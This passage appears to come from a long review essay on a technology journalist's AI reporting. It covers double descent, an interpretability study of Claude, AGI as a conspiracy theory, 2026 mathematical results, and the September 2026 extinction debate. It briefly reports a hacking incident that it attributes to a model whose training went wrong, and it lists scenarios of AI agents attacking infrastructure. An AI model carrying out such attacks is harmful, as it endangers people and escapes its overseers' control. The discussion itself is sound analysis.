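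The peak usually comes where a model has just enough parameters to fit all its training examples. Only one curve fits at that point, and it is probably wiggly. With more parameters, many curves fit, and training may settle on a smoother one. This is roughly Belkin's explanation, though he told Heaven he had since learned from LLMs how little it covered.

Alicia Curth, a statistician at the University of Cambridge, and her colleagues think the second fall is an illusion. They argue that the number of parameters is a poor measure of a model's complexity, because adding parameters sometimes makes a model more complex and sometimes less. With a better measure, large models might behave as classical statistics predicts. Curth told Heaven that the mathematics needed to explain large models already exists, which is in tension with his headline. But her argument is about one curve, and it wouldn't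 explain an example from Boaz Barak of Harvard, in which a model learns to solve maths problems in English, is then trained on some French literature, and can afterwards solve maths problems in French.

That July Heaven took a broader view in *What is AI?* (2024), a long essay that opens with incompatible things people say about AI, including that it is humanlike, that it is alien, that it is our final invention and that it is "marketing jargon from 1955". Heaven defines AI as a catchall for technologies that make computers do things people think require intelligence when a person does them, such as driving or answering questions. This definition fits how people use the word quite well, but it also means that what counts as AI changes with opinion. Arithmetic was once skilled work, yet hardly anyone now calls a pocket calculator AI. The physicist Robert Logan took up the same question that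 autumn in a journal article, *What is AI? An Interesting Question and a Probe* (2024).

### Looking inside a model

Researchers see grokking from outside, by testing a model as it trains. In January 2026, Heaven wrote about interpretability researchers, who try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. According to TechSpot's summary, *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms*, models have hundreds of billions of parameters, too many to read like a program, so these researchers study them the way biologists study animals.

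Heaven's article describes an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, asked Claude whether bananas are yellow and whether they are red. Claude said yes to the first question and no to the second. The researchers traced what happened inside the model between each question and its answer, and found that it used different mechanisms for the true claim and the false one, rather than looking up the colour of bananas and comparing it with the claim both times. One part of the model supplies the fact that bananas are yellow, and another supplies the judgement that the sentence "bananas are yellow" is true.

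If stating a fact and judging a statement are separate processes, a model can contradict itself without any intention to deceive, and asking it whether its last answer was true may test the wrong process. It is unclear how far the finding extends beyond simple facts. Having two separate processes is not evidence that "something is present" in conversations with AI, although Innovation Toronto, a website that summarised the article, took the finding as support for that sense.

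### AGI as a conspiracy theory

Heaven (2025) returns to the subject of his 2020 feature with much less patience in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, published on 30 October 2025 in a series about conspiracy theories. He says that AGI is "a lot like" a conspiracy theory, but admits that the analogy is imperfect and says he does not mean to dismiss the field's results.

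He bases the comparison on three features of conspiracy theories. They are flexible enough to survive failed predictions, they promise a better future to people who uncover a hidden truth, and they offer salvation from the horrors of the world. Near the end he adds a fourth, a powerful group behind the scenes. He suggests that this group is the people who promote AGI, since they profit from it.

The best part of the essay is Heaven's history of the term "artificial general intelligence". In 2007 the researcher Ben Goertzel needed a title for a book about humanlike AI, and Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested the term. Legg told Heaven that he hadn't had an especially clear definition and hadn't felt he needed one. Goertzel helped set up an annual conference, and Legg took the term with him to DeepMind in 2010.

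Eliezer Yudkowsky, meanwhile, was warning that AGI would probably be a catastrophe, but he also helped to bring about the companies that he thinks will cause it. The investor Peter Thiel gave early money to Yudkowsky's institute. Yudkowsky is credited with introducing Thiel to DeepMind's founders, and Thiel became one of the company's first big investors and later helped to set up OpenAI. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI.

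Heaven quotes two firm believers at length, Goertzel and David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal who thinks superhuman AI will kill everybody. Most of the other people he interviewed study technology from outside, including the ethicist Shannon Vallor, the sociologist Kelly Joyce and Jeremy Cohen, who studies conspiracy thinking. Cohen once researched a group in Arizona whose members believed they were immortal, and when some of them died, the others decided the dead must have done something wrong.

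Heaven sees something similar in the reaction to GPT-5, which disappointed many enthusiasts in the summer of 2025. They pushed back their dates for AGI instead of doubting that it would come. But a sensible forecaster would have moved the date too. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance to AGI soon, 40% to AGI later and 20% to never, and a disappointing model is half as likely if AGI is coming soon as it is otherwise. After the disappointment, the chances should be 25%, 50% and 25%. "Later" gains the most, and "never" gains a little. A believer whose "never" stays at zero whatever happens would look like Cohen's immortals, but Heaven doesn't show that this is typical. Krueger, for example, told him that nobody knows for sure.

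The vagueness of the term "AGI" is a problem, but a limited one. Definitions that Google DeepMind researchers collected in 2023 variously required a machine to learn, to make money, or to have a body and perhaps make coffee. Someone who predicts "AGI by 2030" can therefore always claim to have been right, or not to have been wrong yet. This doesn't mean that AI will stop improving or that more exact forecasts are mistaken. Anyone can check a prediction that a model will prove a particular theorem by a particular date, whether or not the forecaster believes in AGI.

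Critics can also misuse the point. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, saying that the notion of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong". That can't be true if the idea is too vague to disprove.

The account of who profits has the same limits. An unnamed executive at an AI company told the magazine that AGI always has to be six months to a year away, because a longer wait would put off recruits from Jane Street, a trading firm. This is a good reason to discount the dates executives give, but it isn't evidence about when AGI will arrive. Krueger's warnings also don't obviously make him any money.

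Heaven's last argument is that intelligence is not a quantity engineers can keep increasing, since some Nobel laureates are bad at the piano. One reader replied in a forum that a computer "doesn't have to be smarter than you" if it is faster or there are more copies of it. A data centre that did ten years of a team's work every afternoon would change the world even if a clever person could have had all the same thoughts. I think the reader's argument is stronger. AGI is usually defined as competence at many tasks, and a machine can have that even if minds can't be ranked on a single scale.

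Other responses mostly approved of the essay rather than examining its argument closely. Mind Matters News presented it as a blunt statement of what its readers already knew. Genetic Literacy Project's *The fear that AI machines will soon be smarter than humans* (2025) republished part of it under a headline that calls the fear "just another conspiracy theory", without Heaven's qualification.

His complaint about costs doesn't depend on the analogy. OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia had just announced a partnership worth up to $100 billion, with at least 10 gigawatts of computing. Christopher Symons, a scientist at a health-care AI company, said that spending such sums on something so nebulous was a missed opportunity when there were practical problems to solve. Even Krueger agreed that the industry was neglecting uses such as better health care.

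### The hype correction and the results of 2026

*The great AI hype correction of 2025*, published on 15 December 2025, introduced a package of articles about resetting expectations of AI. People were asking at the time whether AI had made life better in any meaningful way, and some suspected a financial bubble, according to the magazine's prize entry, *Hype Correction*, on the Online Journalism Awards site. Heaven asked what would be left "when the wow factor is gone".

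In January 2026 he interviewed Kevin Weil of OpenAI about AI in science and concluded in the article that LLMs could not yet make game-changing discoveries. When Heaven was a guest on an American radio programme in April 2025, a caller had made the stronger claim that AI only amalgamates what is already on the internet.

The verdict lasted about nine months, until OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October 2026, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch (2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, reported that the company withdrew the three because of a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them, mostly from a single prompt.

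A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, came in November. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which for numbers *s* greater than 1 is

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/4<sup>*s*</sup> + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, where it equals zero at infinitely many points. Under the hypothesis, all of these points except a well-understood set lie on the line where the real part of *s* is 1/2. Their positions determine how the prime numbers are distributed, and many other theorems assumed the hypothesis was true. The proof is a major discovery by ordinary standards.

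Heaven had written "yet" in his January article, so the results made it out of date but did not show that it was wrong at the time. They are stronger evidence against the radio caller's view and Heaven's 2020 scrapbook comparison. Gebru and Bender (2026), two prominent critics of the industry, argued in the magazine that September that AI's recent mathematical results were less novel than they looked. That argument is much harder to make about problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

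The December article fares better in the comparison because it was largely about whether AI products were living up to their sellers' promises. A proof about prime numbers is weak evidence about whether a company's chatbot saves it money or whether investors have paid too much for data centres. It also doesn't settle whether AGI has arrived. Mathematics is only one field, and it is unusual because a computer can check an answer completely.

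### The September 2026 warnings

The debate about extinction came back in the month before OpenAI's manuscripts. Franzen (2026) recounts the events in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, saying that the company and OpenAI, a former employer, were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for companies and countries to cooperate in pacing development of the most advanced AI.

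Heaven responded with *The AI industry has taken a doomer turn. What now?* (2026). He pointed out how improbable it was that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk had all backed Amodei. Only a few months earlier, Musk and Altman had been attacking each other's reputations in court. The article traces the alarm to a hacking incident, which it attributes to a model's training going wrong rather than to the model being too clever. It also suggests that the companies may have been more interested in dealing with their own troubles than in reducing risk.

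The diagnosis is still a cause for concern, because a capable model with faulty training is the kind of broken system that Hendrycks warned Heaven about in 2023.

MIT Technology Review also held an online Roundtable for subscribers on whether AI would kill us all. Readers asked more questions than the 30-minute session could fit, including "Am I going to die?", so Heaven and Grace Huckins, an AI reporter at the magazine, wrote answers to some of them in *Could AI really kill us all? Your questions, answered* (2026).

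Huckins replied that everyone does, and that AI might well be the cause for some. AI-equipped drones were already killing people in Ukraine. She thought it unlikely that AI would kill everyone, but she took the people who had long predicted disaster seriously because they had been uncomfortably accurate about AI's abilities and how hard it is to make AI behave as people want.

The second answer must be Heaven's. He said the reader's chance of dying because of AI was above zero and gave three ways it could happen: a swarm of AI agents attacking vital infrastructure, a new AI-designed pathogen, or an economic collapse leading to war or famine. He thought the pathogen and the collapse were possible but unlikely, while attacks by agents seemed less far-fetched to him than they once had. He said AI would not kill all of humanity.

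Since 2023, when he described the feared futures as a string of what-ifs, he had therefore changed his view only on disasters that leave survivors. A flat "no" is a strong claim about something so uncertain. Huckins's "unlikely" is easier to defend, and her point about track records deserved a reply.

### Broadcasts and events

Heaven's job title in the written answers is still senior editor for AI. He also wrote one side of an exchange with Tim Bradshaw of the Financial Times about what AI will have done to the world by 2030. The exchange was part of The State of AI, a joint series by the two publications. SXSW London listed him as a speaker in 2025 and 2026.

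He has also been a guest on Science Friday, an American radio programme, in segments on AGI, the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the use of AI in drug development. In April 2025 he appeared with Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in responsible AI, in *What Artificial General Intelligence Could Mean For Our Future*. The host, Ira Flatow, asked him to define AGI.

"I have no idea," Heaven said. He then offered the meaning he thought companies had in mind, a system that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks as well as a person can, and took it apart. Which tasks count as cognitive, how many must the system do, and as well as which people? Chowdhury thought companies left the term vague on purpose, so that the public would fill in the story and frighten itself. She added that OpenAI and Microsoft had a definition with a price on it, $200 billion in revenue. (Earlier press reports had put the figure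 at $100 billion in profits.)

Heaven, half joking, called this probably the best definition available because "at least it's precise and clear". But precision isn't enough, because a company could reach the figure by selling many narrow tools, and a system that could do everything a person can might never reach it if competitors gave similar systems away.

The other host, Flora Lichtman, had used Google's chatbot Gemini to generate a question about the most useful step humanity could take to prepare for AGI. Heaven said that he didn't expect AGI any time soon, though some company would probably soon call its latest system AGI. He said he was "constantly wowed" by the technology, but would rather people thought about how existing systems were going to affect the world.
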